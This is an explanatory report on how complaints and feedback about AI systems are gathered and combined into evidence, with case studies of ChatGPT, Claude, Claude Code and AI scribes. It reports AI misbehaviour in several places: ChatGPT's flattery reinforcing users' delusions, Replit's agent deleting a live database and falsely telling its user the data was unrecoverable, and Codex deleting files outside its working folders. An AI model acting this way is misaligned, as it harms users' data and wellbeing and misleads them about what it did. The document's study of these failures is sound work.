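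The company's priorities at the time may help explain this. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even a support worker who understood Brooks's situation might still have struggled to find a colleague responsible for handling it.

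OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, such as by encouraging breaks during long sessions. The statement didn't cover how the support desk had responded to him. This is a single case, and it became public because it went so badly. People whose complaints OpenAI handled well have less reason to share their private conversations with a researcher.

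### The people who read users' chats

People at OpenAI read conversations for at least two purposes, one of which is to look for danger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

These readers have to decide whether somebody is at risk or is planning to hurt others. They may well conclude that the company should act against a user. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it removes access for people who try to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. This can prevent serious harm, but it doesn't fix a fault in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether these few readers also handle reports about bad answers. If they do, they have to divide their attention between those reports and conversations about suicide and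 violence.

A much larger group grades ChatGPT's answers so that OpenAI can improve the model. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work. They read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, then rate and criticise the replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

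Contractors may be better than users at catching flattery, since they are not the ones being flattered. But they see only the conversations that OpenAI sends them, and may not know enough about the user's life to recognise that a plausible answer was wrong. For example, a user who asks about a medicine may know they are pregnant but not tell the chatbot, so a contractor reading the conversation would not know either.

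The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs software to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the software can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

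Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't realise people are reading their chats. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users this, and the company pointed to a help page only after the story came out. OpenAI lists four reasons authorised staff and outside contractors may read chats: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing problems with the product, handling legal matters, and improving its models (unless the user has opted out). It logs each time someone opens a user's content.

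Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that the company does this for users who have turned on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Google warns Gemini users that human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read some of the data it collects. It asks users not to enter anything confidential.

### What else the company gets

A click on the thumbs-down can hand over far more than the answer above it. The table sets out what the three companies say about ratings in their consumer chatbots. OpenAI's terms come from *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Anthropic's from *Is my data used for model training?*

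| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation that goes with a rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The associated conversation |
| Material from connected apps | Not stated | Left out, unless someone has copied it into the chat | Included where Gemini used it |
| How long the company keeps it | Not stated | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years after review |
| Link to the user's account | Not stated | Removed before use | Removed from reviewed feedback |
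| Possible use in training | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training | Yes | Yes |

Users who have told OpenAI not to train on their conversations may be surprised that pressing thumbs-down to report a disturbing answer gives the company permission to train on that whole conversation. There are good reasons to want a model to learn from its mistakes, although training on ratings has its own problems. But a person can want OpenAI to fix an answer without wanting it to train on the private things they said earlier in the conversation.

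Rating a response can also make the company keep the conversation for longer. Under *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days if the user doesn't allow training, but keeps any feedback they submit for five years. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the user's account or has to keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI doesn't explain whether either exception covers rated conversations.

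Companies have a strong practical reason to collect the entire conversation. A chatbot's answer can depend on something the user wrote 50 messages earlier, and an engineer who sees only the last exchange may be unable to reproduce the fault. Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to users' chats, so a rating may let them examine a problem they otherwise couldn't. In Brooks's case, the danger came from hundreds of hours of flattering replies, any one of which would have looked fairly harmless.

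The same rule discourages people from reporting their most private conversations, which may include some of the worst failures. Someone who has told a chatbot about an affair or an illness has to weigh the value of a report against the chance that a stranger will read the whole conversation. Removing the account name doesn't help much if the chat mentions an employer, a town and a rare diagnosis. A company could let users choose which messages to send, but they would sometimes leave out the one that explains the fault. People can already do something similar by copying the relevant part into an email.

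A workplace conversation may also contain other people's confidential information. According to Google, a report on an answer from Gemini in its office software includes the prompts and any documents or emails that Gemini had as context. In Gemini Notebook, a Google research tool, a rating can include Gemini chats in the notebook even if the user has turned off activity saving, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*.

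Anthropic doesn't train on its business customers' conversations by default, but it may do so when an employee rates an answer. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how an organisation's account owners can switch off the rating buttons for everyone. A law firm with confidential cases could sensibly do this, but its lawyers would then need another way to report an invented precedent to Anthropic, such as an email with the client's details removed.

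## How separate reports are combined into evidence

A single report can show that something happened, but it seldom shows how often or why. If Allan Brooks's complaint had reached an engineer at OpenAI, the engineer could not have told from one very long conversation that went badly whether ChatGPT was doing the same to thousands of people or had gone wrong once. A chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Users also misread answers, and some complain about answers that were right.

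Some faults show up only when many cases are compared. If a bank's software turns down a loan applicant with healthy finances, she can't tell from her own case whether it treats people like her worse than others. Some participants in the 2022 diary study by DeVos and colleagues were similarly unsure whether to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful without knowing what it did to other people.

Innocent explanations for a report become less likely as similar reports arrive. If ten strangers each describe the same wrong drug dose, they probably haven't all misread the answer. But this reasoning only works if they noticed the error independently. If nine of them complained after reading the tenth person's post, the company has little more evidence than that post alone provided.

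### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues call their proposal for combining reports "aggregated individual reporting". It has three parts:

1. *Individual reports.* People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. *Aggregation over time.* Whoever runs the scheme keeps combining the reports to work out how the system behaves.
3. *Action when a condition is met.* Certain patterns in the reports lead the organiser to do something about them.

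In one hypothetical scheme, OpenAI would collect transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users. If the reports showed widespread, dangerous sycophancy in a new model, OpenAI would restore the previous version and investigate why its own tests had missed the problem. A hospital could run a similar scheme for software it buys. It couldn't change the product, but it could report any pattern of problems to the developer and warn its staff.

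A developer that collects the reports knows when it released each update and can fix what it finds, but it can also ignore the results or keep them to itself. An outside group knows little beyond what people send it and has to rely on the press or the courts to get anything changed.

A thumbs-down button provides only the first of the three parts, and bug bounties usually deal with each report separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme with all three parts that is in mainstream use for an AI system, though developers may well have private ones.

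Social media sometimes combines reports by accident. When people complained about the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter made it obvious that many users agreed. Around the same time, people posted long personal stories on Reddit about ChatGPT feeding a relative's delusions, and these looked more like separate misfortunes. Dai and colleagues suspect that this is one reason OpenAI acted less decisively on the delusions. A simpler reason they give is that restoring an old version fixed the flattery but would not have fixed the delusions.

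### Finding two reports in a thousand

In the earlier invented example, a failure that spoiled 1,000 conversations a day produced two reports a day. Suppose the company also gets an average of 1,000 reports a day about everything else, which is the background rate. The daily count varies even when nothing has changed. If people report independently of each other, it typically varies by about the square root of the average, or 32 reports. Days with 970 or 1,030 reports are normal, so nobody would notice a rise from 1,000 to 1,002.

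Waiting helps, but very slowly. After *n* days there are 2*n* extra reports, and the typical variation in the total is √(1,000*n*). The extra reports take 2,250 days, or more than six years, to reach three times that variation.

Now suppose the company sorts its reports by subject, and one narrow category, dangerous advice about household chemicals, normally gets one report every two days. The same two extra reports a day are all in this category.

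| In one week | All reports | Household chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal number of reports | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Typical variation | 84 | 1.9 |
| Extra reports from the fault | 14 | 14 |
| Extra reports divided by typical variation | 0.2 | 7.5 |

The category gets 17 or 18 reports that week instead of three or four. Chance alone would produce 17 or more in about one week in five million.

The company could wait three days before reacting, by which time it would have seven or eight reports instead of the usual one or two. In a category with so few reports, seven or more would arrive by chance in roughly one three-day period in a thousand. Seven reports are therefore good evidence if the company watches only one category, but if it watches 1,000 such categories, it should expect about one false alarm every three days.

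Sorting reports by content therefore matters at least as much as getting more of them. If the company got twice as many people to report but didn't sort the reports, it would have four extra reports among 2,000, still far too few to notice. Anthropic has described the same difficulty in telling early complaints about Claude from noise.

Sorting can also hide a fault. If one reviewer files the chlorine gas recipe under cleaning, another under factual errors and a third under dangerous content, no category's count will rise by much. A thumbs-down with no explanation is even harder to file, although the company can try to guess the problem from the attached conversation.

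### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

A company can also sort reports by who sent them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the complaints about wrong medical answers, which is 1.75 times their share of the users. Either they get more wrong answers than other people, or they are more likely to complain about the ones they get.

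The test separates these explanations by assuming a limit on the second one. In symbols:

- *β* is how over-represented the group is: its share of reports is at least *β* times its share of users.
- *b* is the most that the group could be over-reporting: for each harmful event, it sends at most *b* times as many reports as the average user.
- *RR* is the group's relative risk: how often the harm happens to its members, divided by how often it happens to users in general.

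The group sends at least *β* times as many reports per person as average. Readiness to complain can account for a factor of at most *b*, so harm has to account for the rest:

*RR* ≥ *β* / *b*

If a group is over-represented in reports by a factor of 1.75 and over-reports by a factor of at most 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. This means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

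A company would want to run this test after every new report to learn of problems early. Ordinary significance tests don't allow that, because anyone who checks often enough will eventually see a fluke. One version that Dai and colleagues tried avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. For example, the company might want to know whether a group with 10% of the users sends more than 20% of the reports. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each report will come from the group. With one possible bet size, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9.

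If the group sends 20% of the reports, these bets break even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that the money ever reaches $290 is then at most 1 in 290, however long the company keeps betting. If the group sends 40% of the reports, the money will eventually reach $290. A company that tests 29 groups at once, and flags a group only when its money reaches $290, has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them.

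### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first tried three versions of the test on real reports to VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects. Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. The researchers took the reports mentioning myocarditis in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. All three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 came next, between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators had authorised a vaccine for those aged 12 to 15 only on 10 May.

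The studies that confirmed young men as the worst affected group came later and used more data. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, unlike anyone working in early 2021. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have provided that hint at the time.

The mortgage experiment was harder. The researchers used 2019 records from three large US lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No actual complaints existed, so they simulated who would complain about a refusal. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. The table gives average results for the betting version over 100 runs.

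| Who complains most | Reports needed, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, *β* = 1.6 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 2,714 | 1.75 |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 1,688 | 1.71 |

The test found groups that lenders had refused more often, even when most complaints came from people with weak applications. But showing a greater degree of over-representation took several times as many reports, and a chatbot company might wait a long time to receive 4,000 reports about one kind of failure.

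The results were also better than the formula guarantees. In the last row, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per unfair refusal as the average applicant. With *β* at 1.6, the formula guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.6 / 2.7, or about 0.6, so the group could still be doing better than average. A faster version of the test did go wrong in this case, as the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

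The assumed limit *b* fails when one group complains far more readily than others. If people over 65 send twice as many reports per wrong answer as the average user, their factor of 1.75 no longer shows that they get more wrong answers. The company can't determine *b* from the reports alone, so it would have to check a sample of each group's conversations for failures and count how many of those failures were reported. Underreporting may be worse for safety, because a group that rarely complains, such as people in the middle of a delusion, could suffer a great deal without it ever showing up in the reports.

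The groups can also be batches or versions of a product rather than kinds of people. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find out whether the manufacturer made some of them badly. A chatbot company could compare versions of its model in the same way. This would help with faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which affected all kinds of users and so might not have raised any one group's share of the complaints. If a new version handled 10% of conversations and drew 30% of the complaints, the company would have a reason to investigate it, though some of the extra complaints might come from people who complain about any change.

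### What doctors' comments revealed about AI scribes

Those methods require someone to decide on the categories or groups in advance, but clustering software can suggest categories from the reports themselves. It turns each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then puts similar comments into clusters. People read the clusters and name them.

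*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines doctors' comments about an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors in a large US hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025. The doctors could comment on each note inside the app, and 55 of them left 467 comments on just under 1% of the appointments.

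At first, the software left 148 comments unsorted, although they clearly included safety problems, and formed groups from praise and fragments such as "Hi". The researchers removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety and ran it again. Of the remaining 390, 18.5% were about medication, such as wrong doses or vague instructions for tapering off a drug. Another 15.1% were about missing parts of important discussions, including the risks of surgery, and 9.5% were about confusion over who had said what or whose history it was. Any one doctor might have put an error such as a misspelt drug name down to bad luck, but the combined comments showed which kinds of error recurred.

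The hospital can't use these percentages to work out which errors the scribe makes most often. The second-largest cluster, with 17.2% of the comments, was about sleep medicine, and it seems to exist mainly because one sleep specialist wrote a lot of feedback. The most active doctor sent 151 comments, while 415 doctors sent none. When Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments from each doctor, a sleep cluster of 13 comments remained. At least three of those must have come from someone else, so the specialist may have been reporting a real problem, even if unusually often.

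A separate survey of doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes, found similar errors. Some doctors also praised the software, saying it prevented mistakes they made when typing while listening. The comments in the app are good evidence that medication errors occur, but weak evidence about whether the scribe makes patients less safe overall.

### What three years of Reddit posts revealed about ChatGPT

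Public posts are messier than doctors' comments, but there are many more of them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to identify recurring subjects and a language model to label the posts, and tracked each subject's daily share of posts.

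The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about companionship or attachment rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the increases, because OpenAI had added a memory feature to ChatGPT the month before.

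To work out when somebody watching the forum could have noticed the change, the researchers built a monitor that repeatedly tests whether a subject's share of posts has grown beyond its past level. The monitor also learns a new set of subjects when the old set no longer describes the posts well. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made GPT-4o's personality a public issue.

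The result depended on having a good category and on someone choosing to watch it. The software had identified therapy as a subject by March 2023, but it had only 16 weeks of posts to learn from, and tests using that early version never raised an alert. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at around the same time, but few safety teams would have thought to treat them as a warning.

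OpenAI might not have learned much from an alert in October 2024. It had discussed emotional reliance in its safety document for GPT-4o that August, and a year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been following the issue for about a year. Posts about therapy can also increase without an increase in harm. In 20% of posts about therapy but not companionship, the writer told a personal story of ChatGPT having a positive impact. The monitor could have given OpenAI a reason to investigate sooner, but someone would still have had to find out whether the people posting were better or worse off.

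What people post about an AI system can differ greatly from how they use it. In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the 1,332 complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment, while OpenAI's researchers had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that way. Dai and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how much this use matters to people. It could also mean that attached users are more likely to complain than programmers, which is the same problem as the unknown *b*.

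### Campaigns, duplicates and publicity

Combining reports becomes harder when people organise to submit them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to the financial companies concerned, received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the agency blames credit-repair firms that use complaints as a business tool, influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can act for consumers. The CFPB says that until it fixes the system, it can't rely on the complaints to show what consumers are experiencing.

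Some of these many complaints may have been justified. The three big credit-reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 by giving consumers relief other than money, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and they reported correcting or deleting more inaccurate records. But companies had used the categories for closed complaints differently, so these totals are uncertain too.

The CFPB now makes people who create an account confirm an email address and a phone number, and it tells anyone complaining for someone else to say so. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, a lawyer says that real disputes are getting lost among boilerplate ones. The head of a debt collection agency predicts in the same article that extra hurdles will deter honest people and barely slow dishonest ones. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had already argued that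 obstructing complaints would undermine law enforcement, because state officials use complaints as an early warning.

A sincere campaign can be misleading too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored it, before retiring it in February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and argues that they contain information about what people lose when a company replaces a model. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern, because people may resist the removal of a model that is good at emotional rapport. A company that only counted the posts would learn that people wanted GPT-4o back, but not whether the model was good for them. Wu sorted the posts by the reasons people gave, which is more useful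 than counting them.

A company combining reports looks for similar ones, so it has to handle duplicates carefully. Twenty reports of the same bad answer are evidence of a pattern only if they come from different people. The company can count people instead of reports, or limit how much each person adds. A Brazilian study of children's reactions to Covid-19 vaccines, *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, removed duplicate records and ignored any reaction with fewer than three reports for a vaccine. The same minimum would be risky for a chatbot that tells someone to mix bleach and vinegar, because the company would ignore the first two reports.

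Publicity can increase the number of reports even when the problem has not become more common. Researchers who study drug side effects call this notoriety bias. During the pandemic, constant news about Covid-19 vaccines reminded people to report, according to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*. A news story about chlorine gas could likewise lead thousands of people to test their own chatbots. The company can check whether reports were already rising before the story came out, and whether the new reports describe answers people got in ordinary use.

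Flawed reports can still help identify real problems. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* used 21 years of VAERS reports to look for links between vaccines and this rare nerve disorder, and counted a link only when four statistical methods agreed. Several of the links matched findings from studies that didn't rely on such reports.

### Missing context and missing successes

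Five reports that include the question, the answer and what happened next are more useful than a hundred that contain only the words "bad answer". The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which looks for side effects in an international database, therefore gives priority to well-documented reports as well as to unusually frequent ones. In *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, this method uncovered several risks to children, three of which were later added to product labels. Chatbot companies can document reports more easily because they can attach the transcript. A single transcript may not be enough for a problem that builds up over weeks, so Dai and colleagues suggest also letting people report a series of conversations, including a partner's or relative's.

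The reports still leave out people who had no problem. As *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* explains about antidepressants, researchers can't calculate the rate of side effects from reports without knowing how many people took the drug. People often forget this. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 100 published studies of such reports, which found that many of the studies overstated how strongly the reports linked a drug to a side effect.

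A chatbot company knows how many conversations it handles, but to calculate an error rate it also needs to know how many went wrong, including those nobody reported. The hospital knew that its doctors had used the scribe 50,123 times, but it couldn't assume that the 99% of notes without a comment were fine, because a busy doctor may correct an error and move on. To get a rate, somebody has to check cases that nobody complained about, and reports can help decide which cases to sample. If users reported that a chatbot was giving dangerous cleaning advice, the company could pick 1,000 conversations about cleaning at random and have a chemist read the answers. If eight were dangerous, the rate would be roughly 0.8% of cleaning conversations.

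## Faults found because users complained

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of faults in Claude that users noticed before its engineers understood them. In both, the company dates each fault and repair and admits which of its own checks failed. These are Anthropic's own versions of events, and it had a reason to be generous in thanking users because the faults had just annoyed them.

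### Three bugs in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Users whose requests went there got worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Some users complained in early August, but the company couldn't tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback.

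Engineers introduced two more bugs on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes left the most likely next word out of the options when Claude was generating text. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

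Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It got rid of the stray characters on 2 September, and on 4 September it corrected the routing and removed the third bug from one model, Haiku 3.5. Staff later noticed complaints about an older model, Opus 3, that fitted the third bug, and they removed it there on 12 September. Of the fixes in the account, the Opus 3 fix is the most clearly linked to particular reports.

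Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the change on a small group. The evaluations missed what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in a test score. Suppose Claude usually gets 80% of a 500-question test right. If 0.8% of the questions (four) go to the wrong servers, Claude's score drops by less than one point even if it fails all four. Chance alone typically moves the score by nearly two points.

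The complaints were also confusing because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there as well. One person could keep getting bad answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Privacy rules restricted Anthropic engineers' access to unreported conversations, which made user reports more valuable. Thousands of failed answers could be on the company's servers without the engineers being able to examine them, but a single reported conversation gave them a failure to reproduce.

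Anthropic would probably have found the stray characters without user complaints. Software can easily check for Thai in an English answer, and the company has since added such a check. The routing bug is harder to judge. When 16% of requests were going wrong, somebody would surely have noticed eventually, but at 0.8% the bug could have lasted for months.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

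The following spring, Claude Code users began complaining that the tool had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
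| Old reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing wrong |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in weeks of testing |

Anthropic made the first change because users complained that Claude, at high effort, sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. After it lowered the default effort level, other users complained that Claude had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change. Anthropic already knew about the trade-off from its own tests, but it learned from the complaints that many users would rather wait for a more intelligent answer.

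The second change contained a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming the session cheaper, but the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working while losing track of its reasons. The bug also seems to have used up people's usage allowances faster than they expected.

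Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its staff's own use of the tool or in its evaluations. The deletion bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that staff were using different builds from the public. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

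Anthropic credits people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online, saying they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It doesn't identify a report that led to a particular discovery. For the third change, complaints prompted engineers to investigate, and they found the fault by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

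Better tools might have caught the deletion bug. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Opus 4.7 wasn't released until 16 April, six days after the fix. Engineers might also have spotted the problem in their own cost figures, because the bug made the system repeatedly process text it would normally have stored.

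### Whether Anthropic listened too slowly

Many users felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had gone from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. She concluded that Claude was "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

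Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He thanked her for the analysis but defended medium effort as the best setting for most users, and explained how to change it. Anthropic reversed that default the next day and fixed the deletion bug three days later. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) still reported that the company had pointed to a post from early March about changing the setting. Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April.

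Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some users said they felt "gaslit". David Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said he was glad Anthropic was addressing the problems but called the month-long wait "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been open and said it had documented the causes in full.

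The complaints were easier to interpret afterwards than at the time. Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had stopped showing Claude's reasoning in February, so anyone analysing saved sessions could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The decline Laurenzo reported also began in late February, before any of the three changes. Several heavy users in the Hacker News thread had noticed no problem, and one person linked to an independent tracker that showed none. Another measured how often he swore per word and found that the rate had risen 4.4-fold in a week. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has", he wrote. Axios also mentions that users may lose patience as they get used to a tool that once felt magical and start to see its flaws.

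After Anthropic's explanation, the developer Simon Willison concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". They were, but users had described the symptoms much better than the cause. A popular theory was that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company denies. If Anthropic had judged the complaints by that theory, it could have dismissed them and left a real bug in place.

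### The emails OpenAI received in March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders at the company received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate, according to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar".

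Little changed for ChatGPT's users until August, five months after the emails, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Allan Brooks's delusions developed in May, during those five months. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It doesn't say how many of these crises happened after the emails, so its count doesn't show how much harm a faster response would have prevented.

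The delay was partly because the senders, as the Times describes them, were thrilled and weren't really complaining, so somebody at OpenAI had to recognise that a happy customer might be in trouble. The company's investigators were also looking for crimes such as fraud and not yet for psychological distress, so they couldn't tell whether the emails came from a few unusual people or represented thousands.

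OpenAI had other evidence that same month, when its researchers and a team at MIT published a study in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to the version of the investigation on MIT's website, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on users.

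Commercial goals probably made OpenAI less inclined to act. The company treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success, and a warm, flattering chatbot brought people back. When OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update in April, it restored the March version, which the Times also counts as sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

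After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. If the company had made a count like this in March, it could have judged how seriously to take the emails.

### What made some reports more useful

Engineers could do little with the emails to Altman. The emails described a relationship that had developed over many conversations, and OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times that year, so there was no single change to undo. By contrast, a user who reports Thai characters in an English answer identifies a fault that the company can search for, reproduce and remove.

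According to Anthropic's accounts, the reports that helped described specific changes, gave examples of unexpected behaviour, or showed patterns across different uses. Another strength of Laurenzo's analysis was its record of how Claude behaved before the decline. A commenter who claimed to have written the report said that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so most other users had only their memories to compare with.

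The date a problem started can be as useful as a description of it. Anthropic says that in 2025 it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Users couldn't have known about the traffic change on Friday, 29 August, but "it got much worse on Friday" would have been a strong clue for anyone with a list of that week's changes. Users can help by saying when a problem started and whether the same request used to work.

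Users can also check whether a fix has worked. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user found that the instructions to be brief were still in Claude Code after Anthropic had announced their removal.

### Repairs of quality and fixes for safety

All six of Anthropic's faults made Claude worse at its job, but none is an obvious safety problem in the narrow sense of injury, abuse or serious misuse. Bad code can still be dangerous. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks, and he warned that beginners wouldn't catch the flaws. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, so these tests hardly show a decline.

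Software that can act on a user's files offers clearer examples. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build an app. According to his account on SaaStr, he lost records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't get them back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that the company automatically separated test databases from live ones, improved recovery of lost data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

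This was a narrow safety fix, and it came within days of one person's complaint. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* says that the database separation was still in beta but would reach all users within weeks. It is a good kind of fix because it protects the live data even if the agent repeats the mistake. Replit might eventually have separated the databases without Lemkin, but it seems to have acted sooner because of his complaint. It probably helped that he posted in public and that the chief executive replied. An unknown customer with the same problem might have heard from a support desk instead.

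OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, is a slower example. In March 2026, users reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that it had deleted files far outside the folders they were working in. One user lost more than 370 gigabytes, and another, who lost 700, asked OpenAI to add safeguards for deletion.

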